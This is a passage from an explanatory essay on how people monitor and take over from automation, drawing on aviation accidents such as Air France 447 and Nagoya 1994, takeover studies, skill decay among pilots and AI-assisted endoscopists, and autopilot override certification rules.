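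Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work. Cancer was rare in that work, and radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When some of them read the same images as a separate set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. An earlier laboratory study of chest images by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of rarity, but it measured how well radiologists distinguished abnormal images from normal ones. That ability can stay the same while radiologists become less willing to report an abnormality.

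It is unclear how far this applies to pilots. They usually watch a few known instruments for a change, often with an alert to help, rather than searching a cluttered picture. But autopilot faults are much rarer than one in 100, and no simulator session is long enough to reproduce that. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

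### What makes pilots notice

Several simulator studies in Gawron's review suggest that pilots notice a fault much sooner if it moves the aircraft in an obvious way. In a 1968 study, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft during an approach, but only five of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift. They took about 16 seconds to detect the first kind and seven to detect the second. Adding a caution light reduced misses.

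A 1997 study tested 24 pilots on four faults. The pilots responded to a rapid uncommanded roll within five seconds. When the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose and wings are level, drifted slowly, they took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond. They had between 290 and 10,000 hours of flying experience, so not all were airline pilots.

Flying by hand doesn't always help a pilot notice a fault. Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling all, some or none of the aircraft's movement. The pilots missed failures only in the part they controlled themselves. C. J. Kessel and Christopher Wickens found the reverse in a simpler tracking task, where people who were steering detected changes faster and more accurately than those who only watched.

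William Rouse argued that steering helps people notice a fault if the controls give useful clues about it and they have enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, steering only takes attention away from monitoring. That would explain why pilots struggling through a landing missed faults that people in an easier task could feel through a joystick. It also means the right amount of automation for noticing faults depends on how busy the pilot is.

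### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As automation did more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood less of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions.

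The pattern is an average, and some experiments do not follow it. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no help with the life-support task or one of three aids. One diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student approved. The more automated aids did not produce more automation bias, though students who had used the third had more trouble returning to manual work. The same article describes an earlier experiment in which people checked the diagnosis more carefully when the computer would act unless they vetoed it. That group may have had more time to check, so the result is hard to interpret.

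Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the meta-analysis more directly in 2020. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that a pattern from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work by trained crews. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. The dispute matters for aviation because airline crews are more like those nuclear operators than like engineering students.

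*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 re-analysis of an experiment with 60 people, examined how soon they reported a gradual decline in an automated aid's reliability. They were less likely to report a small decline if the aid had started at 90 percent reliability than if it had started at 75 percent.

A fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent raises the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75 to 70 percent raises it by a fifth. The change should therefore stand out more with the better aid. Perhaps it did not stand out more because people had come to trust that aid more, or because they reacted to the total number of errors, which was still much lower. In either case, users may be slow to notice when a good system starts to deteriorate.

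### What accident reports can show

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group judged that pilots were overconfident in automation in about a quarter of the 26 accidents it reviewed and out of the loop in over half. These figures are consistent with the experiments, but they do not measure how much more dangerous a flight becomes when its crew is out of the loop.

To work out how much being out of the loop adds to the risk of an accident, researchers would need to know how often crews are out of the loop on flights that end normally. Suppose 14 of the 26 accident crews were out of the loop. If 10 percent of ordinary crews are too, being out of the loop is associated with roughly ten times the risk of an accident, but if half of them are, it makes almost no difference. That number is hard to get, because when pilots lose track of the situation for five minutes in cruise, nobody may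 ever find out, including the pilots themselves.

Hindsight can also inflate the accident figures. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out thought the outcome more predictable than people who did not know it did. Knowing the outcome also made them misjudge what they would have thought without that knowledge. An accident investigator knows which reading mattered and when, so a pilot who was looking at other readings can seem inattentive.

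Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" are often just other names for the failure to notice something. If the only evidence that a crew was complacent is that they missed a fault, complacency can't explain why they missed it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure these states separately, for instance by pausing a simulation and asking people what is happening. That answers the criticism for a well-designed experiment, but accident investigators can't question a crew while the accident is happening.

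### Asiana Flight 214

The crew of Asiana Flight 214 believed the automation was controlling something it was not. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people aboard. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still learning the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot seated behind. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, and the aircraft was too high.

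The pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the target altitude was set to 3,000 feet in case the landing had to be abandoned, and the aircraft was already below that, so the automation added power and began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it no longer controls speed.

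The pilot flying the aircraft thought that the autothrottle would still keep it from getting too slow. When the 777's autothrottle is armed but inactive, it usually activates itself if the speed gets too low, but it does not do so in hold mode. None of the three pilots noticed the word "HOLD" on the mode display. The pilot flying raised the nose to try to stay on the approach path, and with the engines at idle the speed kept falling.

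At 500 feet the aircraft was descending much too fast and the engines were still at idle, so under the airline's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing. At about 200 feet they realised that they were low and slow. They did not begin a go-around (adding power and climbing away) until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

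NTSB investigators blamed the crew's mismanagement of the approach, including inadequate monitoring of airspeed. They also criticised the complexity of the controls and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described them. The autothrottle had not malfunctioned, so a count of malfunctions would leave this accident out, even though the crew needed to override what the aircraft was doing.

More than one mechanism could explain the case. The captain's expectation that the autothrottle would control the speed resembles complacency, but it came from a wrong idea of how the autothrottle worked as well as from past success. The displays showed the falling airspeed throughout, which fits automation bias if he saw it and discounted it, or being out of the loop if he didn't see it. He was flying by hand with the autopilot off, but steering had not kept him aware of what the engines were doing.

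### Seeing the problem and continuing

Airlines set limits for speed, descent rate, engine power and position that an aircraft must meet by a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it does not, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around. Both pilots know the limits and can see on the instruments whether the aircraft meets them. Yet according to widely quoted industry figures, only 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

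Many of these approaches involve no automation error, and pilots fly some of them by hand, so this is not an override rate. But it shows that a clear trigger is not enough to make people intervene. Some crews may not notice that they are outside the limits, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all of the other 97 percent.

In the same figures, 87 percent of unstable approaches landed within all limits, and about 10 percent landed outside at least one, for example by touching down too far along the runway. A crew that continues therefore lands within all limits about nine times in ten. Most of the other landings do not end in an accident either, so each success makes the next unstable approach look safer.

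If every crew had gone around, they would have abandoned nearly nine landings within limits for each one outside them. Going around also has risks, because it requires a sudden climb at low altitude and pilots rarely practise it on normal flights. Whether strict compliance is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad landing is than an unnecessary go-around, but the crew has to decide before knowing how the landing would turn out.

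## How well do people take over, and do they keep the skill?

Whether a pilot decides to step in or the autopilot switches itself off, taking over involves five steps: noticing that something has changed, understanding what it is, deciding what to do, acting, and stabilising the aircraft on a safe path. The steps don't always happen in that order. When an autopilot switches itself off, pilots should steady the aircraft before they look for the cause, because that gives them time to think.

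### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit of the Airbus A330. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. French investigators at the BEA reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed in 2011.

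When the autopilot disconnected, an alarm sounded and the crew noticed immediately. The pilot flying said "I have the controls". But the alarm drew their attention to the disconnection, and the false airspeed reading that had caused it was much harder to see.

They only partly understood the problem. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He then began reading out a rapid series of fault messages, none of which identified airspeed as the problem. Both men had practised a procedure for unreliable airspeed a few months before, but in a simulator exercise that produced no such messages, and neither called for it.

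The pilots also did not agree on what to do. The monitoring pilot saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend, but gave him no altitude or nose angle to aim for. The pilot flying never said what path he was trying to hold.

The pilot had acted within seconds, and his actions caused the danger. As the aircraft rolled to the right, he moved the sidestick rapidly from side to side and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. According to the BEA, the A330's flight controls would have kept it almost level without any nose-up or nose-down input, so he mainly needed to correct the roll gently. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

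At 2:10:49 the crew seemed close to stabilising the aircraft, with the nose lowered to about 6 degrees above the horizon and the roll under control. Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying applied full thrust and raised the nose. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By the time the captain returned, at about 2:11:42, it was descending at 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots mentioned the stall warning before the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

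The BEA offers several reasons why the pilots may not have recognised the stall. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, and the flight director was showing a nose-up command. He may also have remembered the nose angle of 12.5 degrees from the procedure for a stall warning after takeoff. The stall warning later became misleading because it cut out when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose could restart the warning and raising the nose could silence it.

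These explanations are inferences about what the pilots were thinking. But the first part of the crew's response was not unusual. Investigators found that on earlier flights where A330s and similar Airbuses lost airspeed readings in cruise, crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The earlier crews also failed to diagnose the fault, but they kept the aircraft close to its original path until the readings came back.

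### The same event, expected and unexpected

Nobody can know how the Air France crew would have flown if they had expected the autopilot to disconnect, but in a simulator, researchers can give pilots the same emergency with and without warning.

NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and two airline pilots tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in 2013 to find out why pilots in several recent accidents had failed to use skills they had learned in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They presented stalls, wind shear and engine failures on takeoff, each in its familiar training form and also unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in much the same way, but responded later and much less consistently when the events were unexpected.

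Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) objected, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, that this experiment did not check how surprised the pilots were. They gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once expected and once as a surprise. Each time, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly adjusted the trim to push the nose up. For the expected stall, the researchers told pilots it would happen when they crossed a landmark. For the surprise, they told pilots that the session had moved on to illusions of motion and, just as the stall began, asked them to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise first.

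Landman and colleagues checked four parts of the recovery, including whether pilots lowered the nose first and kept it low enough to avoid another stall warning. Pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when they didn't expect the stall. They had practised recoveries from eight upsets earlier in the session, repeating the last one until they got it right, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

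Some of the difference may come from distraction, since pilots in the surprise version looked away from the instruments for the sickness rating. Each pilot also flew without a colleague who might have called out the stall. But distraction is common in real emergencies. The co-pilot on Air France 447, for example, was reading fault messages.

### A quick response in a car

Researchers have done far more takeover experiments with cars than with aircraft. In most of the car experiments, a simulated car drives itself until it warns the driver to take control, and the researchers time the driver's first response. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to nearly 20 seconds.

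Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They responded sooner in more urgent situations, and if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Averages from experiments with repeated trials may therefore be too low for real roads, where a driver may not have needed to take over for months. Conditions that produced longer average times also produced a wider spread, so allowing only enough time for the average driver will leave many others without enough.

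A driver can also respond quickly without being in control. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with five seconds' warning of an obstacle decided sooner than those with seven seconds, but generally handled the manoeuvre worse. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

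Most of these experiments measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or brakes. By that measure, the Air France pilot's takeover was excellent because he quickly took the sidestick, even though the aircraft then crashed. It would be more useful to measure the time until the vehicle is back on a safe path and stays there, and to count failures separately so that they aren't lost in the average.

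### Which flying skills fade?

Pilots can take over poorly even when they still have the skill to fly. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had just shown that they could recover from a stall found it harder when surprised. To find out whether skill fades, researchers need to test pilots on manual flying itself.

In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they practised even occasionally with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off. When they flew by hand without the flight director, they were off course on only one of 48 assigned segments during arrival. They were less precise during go-arounds, when speed strayed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

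The pilots had more trouble when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate with older radio equipment. Most could operate it, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and go-around without a significant error.

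The researchers then introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the alerts that would have reported them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
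| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many still followed the faulty instrument. The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447, and most pilots responded better than that crew, with 14 lowering the nose at the first stall warning. But half of them triggered the warning at least four times before resolving the problem.

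Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also had more stall warnings. Casner's group suggested that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they think about other things. The study can't establish this because it tested only 16 pilots, on one occasion, and less able pilots might also be more easily distracted. It also didn't measure how well these pilots flew earlier in their careers, so "mostly intact" means their hand-flying stayed largely within the researchers' limits. The tests were also harder than a normal flight, because the second pilot would not point out problems.

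Older research has followed the same people over time. In 1971 Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but they had forgotten many of the procedures.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's test of 126 pilots, chosen at random to fly a precision approach by hand, gives more reason for concern about hand-flying. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Casner's result, because a pilot can fly less smoothly after months of long-haul work and still stay within a limit of 10 knots or 300 feet. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work at random, so practice may not account for the whole difference between the two groups.

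### What airlines know about their own pilots

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found manual-handling errors in over 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed. It counted wrong flap settings and missed taxiways as well as poor steering. In the accidents, these errors often occurred together with difficulty flying manually after the automation disconnected, poor crew coordination and inadequate understanding of the automation. The figure therefore includes many mistakes in thinking, and it doesn't measure how many of the accidents better hand-flying would have prevented.

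Almost every group the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could provide direct evidence because airlines don't usually collect it. Trainers also doubted that routine checks would reveal a decline. The exercises pilots have to fly by hand are repetitive and well known, so a pilot can do well on them without being able to cope with anything else.

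Go-arounds give some idea of how pilots perform an ordinary but rarely practised manoeuvre. In go-arounds observed on normal flights, pilots exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, in 98 percent of those that followed an unstable approach. Most such errors are minor, but the pilot has to manage high power, a quick level-off and several changes to the aircraft's configuration in a short time.

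In a survey reported by Halldale in December 2025, a training consultancy questioned heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Thirty percent admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew manually. The consultancy did not test pilots or ask them about their own skills, so the results reflect only managers' views.

The "crisis" in Halldale's headline is based partly on other evidence. In data from one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 percent of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though the landings weren't necessarily bad. A senior instructor also struggled to fly straight and level with the flight controls in direct law, a backup mode without the usual computer assistance. Pilots rarely fly in that mode, so he may never have been good at it. According to one comment in the survey, less experienced pilots practise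 manual flying less than their seniors do. This is more worrying for the future, because some of them may never acquire the skills their seniors are losing.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some use AI that marks suspicious areas on the live video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

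The fall is probably too large to be due to chance, and it is what we would expect if doctors had come to depend on the AI. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have made less effort when the AI was off, which might be easier to fix than a lost ability to see adenomas.

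Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that heavier workloads could explain the result. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before doctors had the AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with it, and tired doctors may miss more. In a commentary published with the study, the endoscopist Omer Ahmad took the result as a warning that doctors' basic skills could be eroding and called for more research.

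The fall is harder to interpret because the study's colonoscopies done with AI in the later period found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. The patients or working conditions may have changed, or doctors may have been searching less carefully even with the AI on.

A better test would be to assign some doctors to use AI regularly and others to work without it, then have both groups examine the same set of recordings unaided. Researchers would know how many adenomas the recordings contained, and repeated tests would show whether any loss of skill lasted after the doctors went back to working alone.

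### How a better checker can weaken the people behind it

Gan and Gan explain how human skill could decline even in an organisation that foresees the loss and makes sensible decisions. In their 2026 model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker, and their skill fades without practice. The organisation chooses how much to spend on practice and training by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors.

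In the model, evidence from the person and the checker adds up:

*D*² = *B* + *H* + *C*.

Here *D* measures how well they can tell faulty work from sound work, *B* is what an untrained person can see, *H* is the skill that training and practice add, and *C* is the checker's contribution. When the checker fails, *C* drops to zero.

Each extra unit of skill helps less when the checker is good. If *H* is 0.48 and people wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, raising *H* by one unit increases detection by about ten percentage points with the weakest checker in the illustration (*C* = 2.25), but by only 0.2 points with the best (*C* = 16). An organisation with the best checker therefore has much less reason to pay for practice, although the skill would matter more if the checker stopped working.

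| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100 percent | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Middle | 31 percent | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Best | None | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 71.5 percent |

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real people. They depend on assumptions about how fast skill fades, what practice costs and how often the checker fails. The result could reverse for a tool that makes expert judgement more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret.

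Over a long period in which the checker is unavailable about a fifth of the time, the organisation using the best checker still misses fewer errors overall, at 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent for the one using the weakest. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. If both organisations kept the same policies, the weakest checker would become the better choice only once an error missed during a failure did nearly three times as much harm as one missed at other times.

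Recovery in the model depends on the organisation noticing the failure and starting to rebuild skill at once. A company reviewing software over several weeks may be able to do that. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has no time to rebuild skill, so the figures for the moment of failure are the relevant comparison. Gan and Gan suggest setting a minimum level of detection without the checker. In their illustration, guaranteeing at least 50 percent detection costs the organisation with the best checker about 15 percent more and the other two organisations nothing extra.

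Organisations with time to spare could also flag more work for a second look. If the organisation with the best checker let false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent when the checker failed, detection would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without more training.

### Do practice rules test what an emergency needs?

US airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days. The rule for US nuclear reactor operators is more demanding. They must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to normal duty. Gan and Gan describe these rules as minimum practice requirements. The rules guard against a pilot or operator returning to work after a long absence with no preparation.

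The recent-experience rule for pilots doesn't require them to diagnose a fault or take over unexpectedly. On Air France 447, the monitoring co-pilot had not landed an A330 for more than two months before that trip. He flew the outward leg to Rio to regain the recent experience his rating required, according to the BEA. Three days later he met the rule but could not make sense of the failure. Both co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for an earlier Airbus type, at low altitude and with the stall expected.

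Besides working enough shifts, which are mostly uneventful, reactor operators must take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. The test and practice are closer to handling a real emergency, and so are the simulator checks that airline pilots take in addition to meeting the takeoff-and-landing rule. But if the operator or pilot knows which failure is coming, the test is a poor measure of how well they would notice and understand it.

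An airline could test those steps by giving crews an unexpected fault, with misleading or missing alerts, and measuring how long they take to return to a stable path. The BEA cautions that simulators can't reproduce every way airspeed readings fail, so pilots also need practice that carries over to faults they haven't seen. In a follow-up to the surprise experiment, members of the same research group found that pilots trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios handled an unexpected problem better than those trained in a predictable order. Airlines would have to keep changing the scenarios, because crews tell one another what happened in the last session.

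## How is override built into an aircraft?

Training can prepare pilots for a sudden takeover, but the aircraft's designers decide how hard the takeover will be. They choose where to put the disconnect button, how the autopilot responds when a pilot pushes against it, and what condition the aircraft is in when the pilot takes control. US certification rules for airliners set detailed limits on these choices.

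### What the rules require

eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (2026) requires a quick disconnect control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel and one for autothrust on the thrust levers. Pilots must be able to reach both while holding the controls. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which describes an accepted way to meet this rule, adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without changing their grip. If the aircraft needs a backup disconnect, a bar on the mode panel is acceptable but a circuit breaker is not.

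Pilots sometimes push against the autopilot without disconnecting it, for example to manoeuvre immediately after a collision alert. The FAA circular uses "override" only for this, although pilots also reject the autopilot's actions when they press the disconnect button. Under the rule, the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot applies force to the controls. The circular recommends that the autopilot disconnect when the force is significant, and gives 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) as a suitable threshold on some aircraft, except during approaches. If the threshold were much lower, a pilot could disconnect the autopilot by bumping the column while climbing into the seat.

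A long, gentle push is harder to design for. The control column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the tail. The much larger stabiliser in front of it also moves on most airliners. Pilots or the autopilot "trim" the aircraft by moving the stabiliser, so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling on the column. But a badly placed stabiliser can overpower the elevator. The circular therefore says that automatic trim should not move the stabiliser against a pilot who is pushing too gently to disconnect the autopilot.

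The rule also limits how much the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disconnects. In normal conditions, the disturbance may cause only a little extra work for the crew or some discomfort for the passengers. In rare conditions or after a failure, it may be larger and even cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The circular recommends an alert if a problem such as continued bad trim could cause a large disturbance at disconnection. The China Airlines 747 that rolled while flying over the Pacific in 1985 had such a problem, because the autopilot had been correcting for a failed engine.

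When the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visual warning and a sound unlike any other in the cockpit. The sound should continue until someone acts, for instance by pressing the disconnect button. The aircraft must also show which mode is active. The position of a switch doesn't meet this requirement because it shows only what a pilot selected.

A separate rule, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), covers alerts to the crew. It divides them by urgency:

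| Alert | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. If the alerting system fails and its false alerts interfere with flying, the crew must have a way to suppress them. But the control must not be so easy to reach that pilots use it by habit, and the cockpit must show clearly when they have suppressed an alert. These requirements took effect in 2011, replacing a 1977 rule that the FAA considered outdated because it dealt with separate coloured lights and not with combined sounds, messages and vibrations.

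The autopilot rule also depends on an assumption about how quickly pilots react. A malfunctioning autopilot must not send the aircraft dangerously off its path, provided that the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". If a manufacturer overestimates how quickly pilots react, an unsafe design can appear to meet this requirement.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was landing an Airbus A300 by hand at Nagoya, Japan. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the go-around levers on the throttles at about 1,000 feet. The engines gained power and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain noticed and told him to cancel go-around mode and descend. The first officer then engaged the autopilot with the mode still active, so the autopilot commanded a climb.

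The pilot pushed the column forward, which moved the elevator to lower the nose. The autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise the nose, and within about 30 seconds the stabiliser had gone from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.3. The pilot tried the trim switches on the control wheel to reduce the force he was pushing against, but they didn't work with the autopilot engaged.

On this aircraft, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in every mode except landing and go-around. In those two modes, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator but not of the stabiliser. The manual described the feature as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, but warned that pushing against the autopilot could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim.

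The crew disconnected the autopilot at about 700 feet, but this was too late because the stabiliser stayed where it was. Airspeed had also fallen, and an automatic stall protection system added thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up. The captain took over without knowing where the stabiliser was, couldn't lower the nose and tried to go around. With still more thrust, the nose rose to about 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

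The cockpit gave the pilots poor information about the stabiliser. The stabiliser's position indicators were outside their view when they looked ahead, and hard to read in the dark. The aircraft could make a sound when the stabiliser moved, but it was designed not to do so while the autopilot was flying.

The Japanese investigators put much of the blame on the crew, but *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) also lists the design of the go-around levers, the lack of a direct warning and the unclear manual as factors. The investigators doubted that training alone could solve the problem, because people think less clearly under stress and pilots rarely use these functions on normal flights.

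Airbus knew about the hazard from three earlier incidents, in which crews of A300s and a similar A310 had pushed against the autopilot until the stabiliser was badly out of position. Near Moscow in 1991, one aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots, and climbed and dived steeply four times before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a change that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed with 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to wait until the computers next needed repair.

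The first officer at Nagoya engaged the autopilot well above 400 feet, so the change would probably have ended the conflict early, as long as he pushed hard enough.

China Airlines completed the modification within five months of the crash. French regulators gave operators 24 months to make it, while the FAA gave US operators 60 days. The crash also influenced the general rules. The older rule, reproduced in the FAA's *Sec. 25.1329 Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots could disengage an autopilot "quickly and positively". In a 1999 policy notice in the Federal Register, the FAA said it wanted a working group to address problems including hazardous out-of-trim conditions. The FAA's 2006 revision of the rule added the ban on creating a hazard when a pilot pushes against an engaged autopilot.

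### Limits that hold and limits that yield

Flight envelope protection stays on when the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies manually. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's control movements into electrical signals to the control surfaces, so software can reduce or block a command that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits.

Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) lists limits on pitch, bank, speed and structural load. Another limit keeps the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, below the point where the wing stalls. In normal conditions, an Airbus pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back gets only the steepest climb the software allows.

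On Boeing's fly-by-wire 777, the crew gets warnings and the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches one of the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999), Ron Rogers of the pilots' union ALPA argued for limits that pilots can override. Airbus stops pilots from pulling more than 2.5 times normal gravity (2.5 g), but the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain might need to pull harder than the limit allows, and Rogers pointed out that overstressing an aircraft damages it less than hitting the ground does. The crew of the China Airlines 747 pulled about 5 g to recover from their dive. This tore off parts of the tail, but they landed safely.

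John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that the aim was to avoid needing such a recovery. He thought an Airbus would have prevented the loss of control by descending to maintain its speed. Airline pilots seldom exceed 1.25 g, so they have little practice at judging how hard to pull near the limit. On an Airbus they can pull the stick all the way back, and the software finds the best angle of attack, applies takeoff thrust and retracts the speedbrakes. The 757 that crashed near Cali did not retract its speedbrakes automatically, and its pilots forgot to do it.

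Rogers wanted a button that would allow an extra half g with each press. Lauber said the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into an actual one, and that Airbus had no data on which to base training for the button.

Hard limits are better if pilots who would pull too hard are much more common than pilots who need to exceed the limit. That seems likely for airliners, but nobody has counted either group. Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents are 89 percent lower on the latest generation of aircraft with envelope protection. However, Airbus has an interest in the figure, and newer aircraft have many other improvements. Airbus also names the 777, whose limits pilots can override, among the aircraft with such protection, so the figure can't show whether hard limits work better than ones pilots can override.

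Both companies' aircraft can fly without the limits in some circumstances. The 777 has a single guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control. Airbus had no equivalent switch in 1999, but its computers automatically remove protections when they detect certain combinations of failures. The aircraft then flies in "alternate law", which keeps some protections, or "direct law", which keeps none and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the stick.

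### Qantas 72

Hard limits are reliable only when their data is accurate. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the autopilot disconnected soon afterwards, and two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

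The computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. If one of the two main readings differed too much from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get past the filter. The computers then lowered the nose as if the wing were close to stalling.

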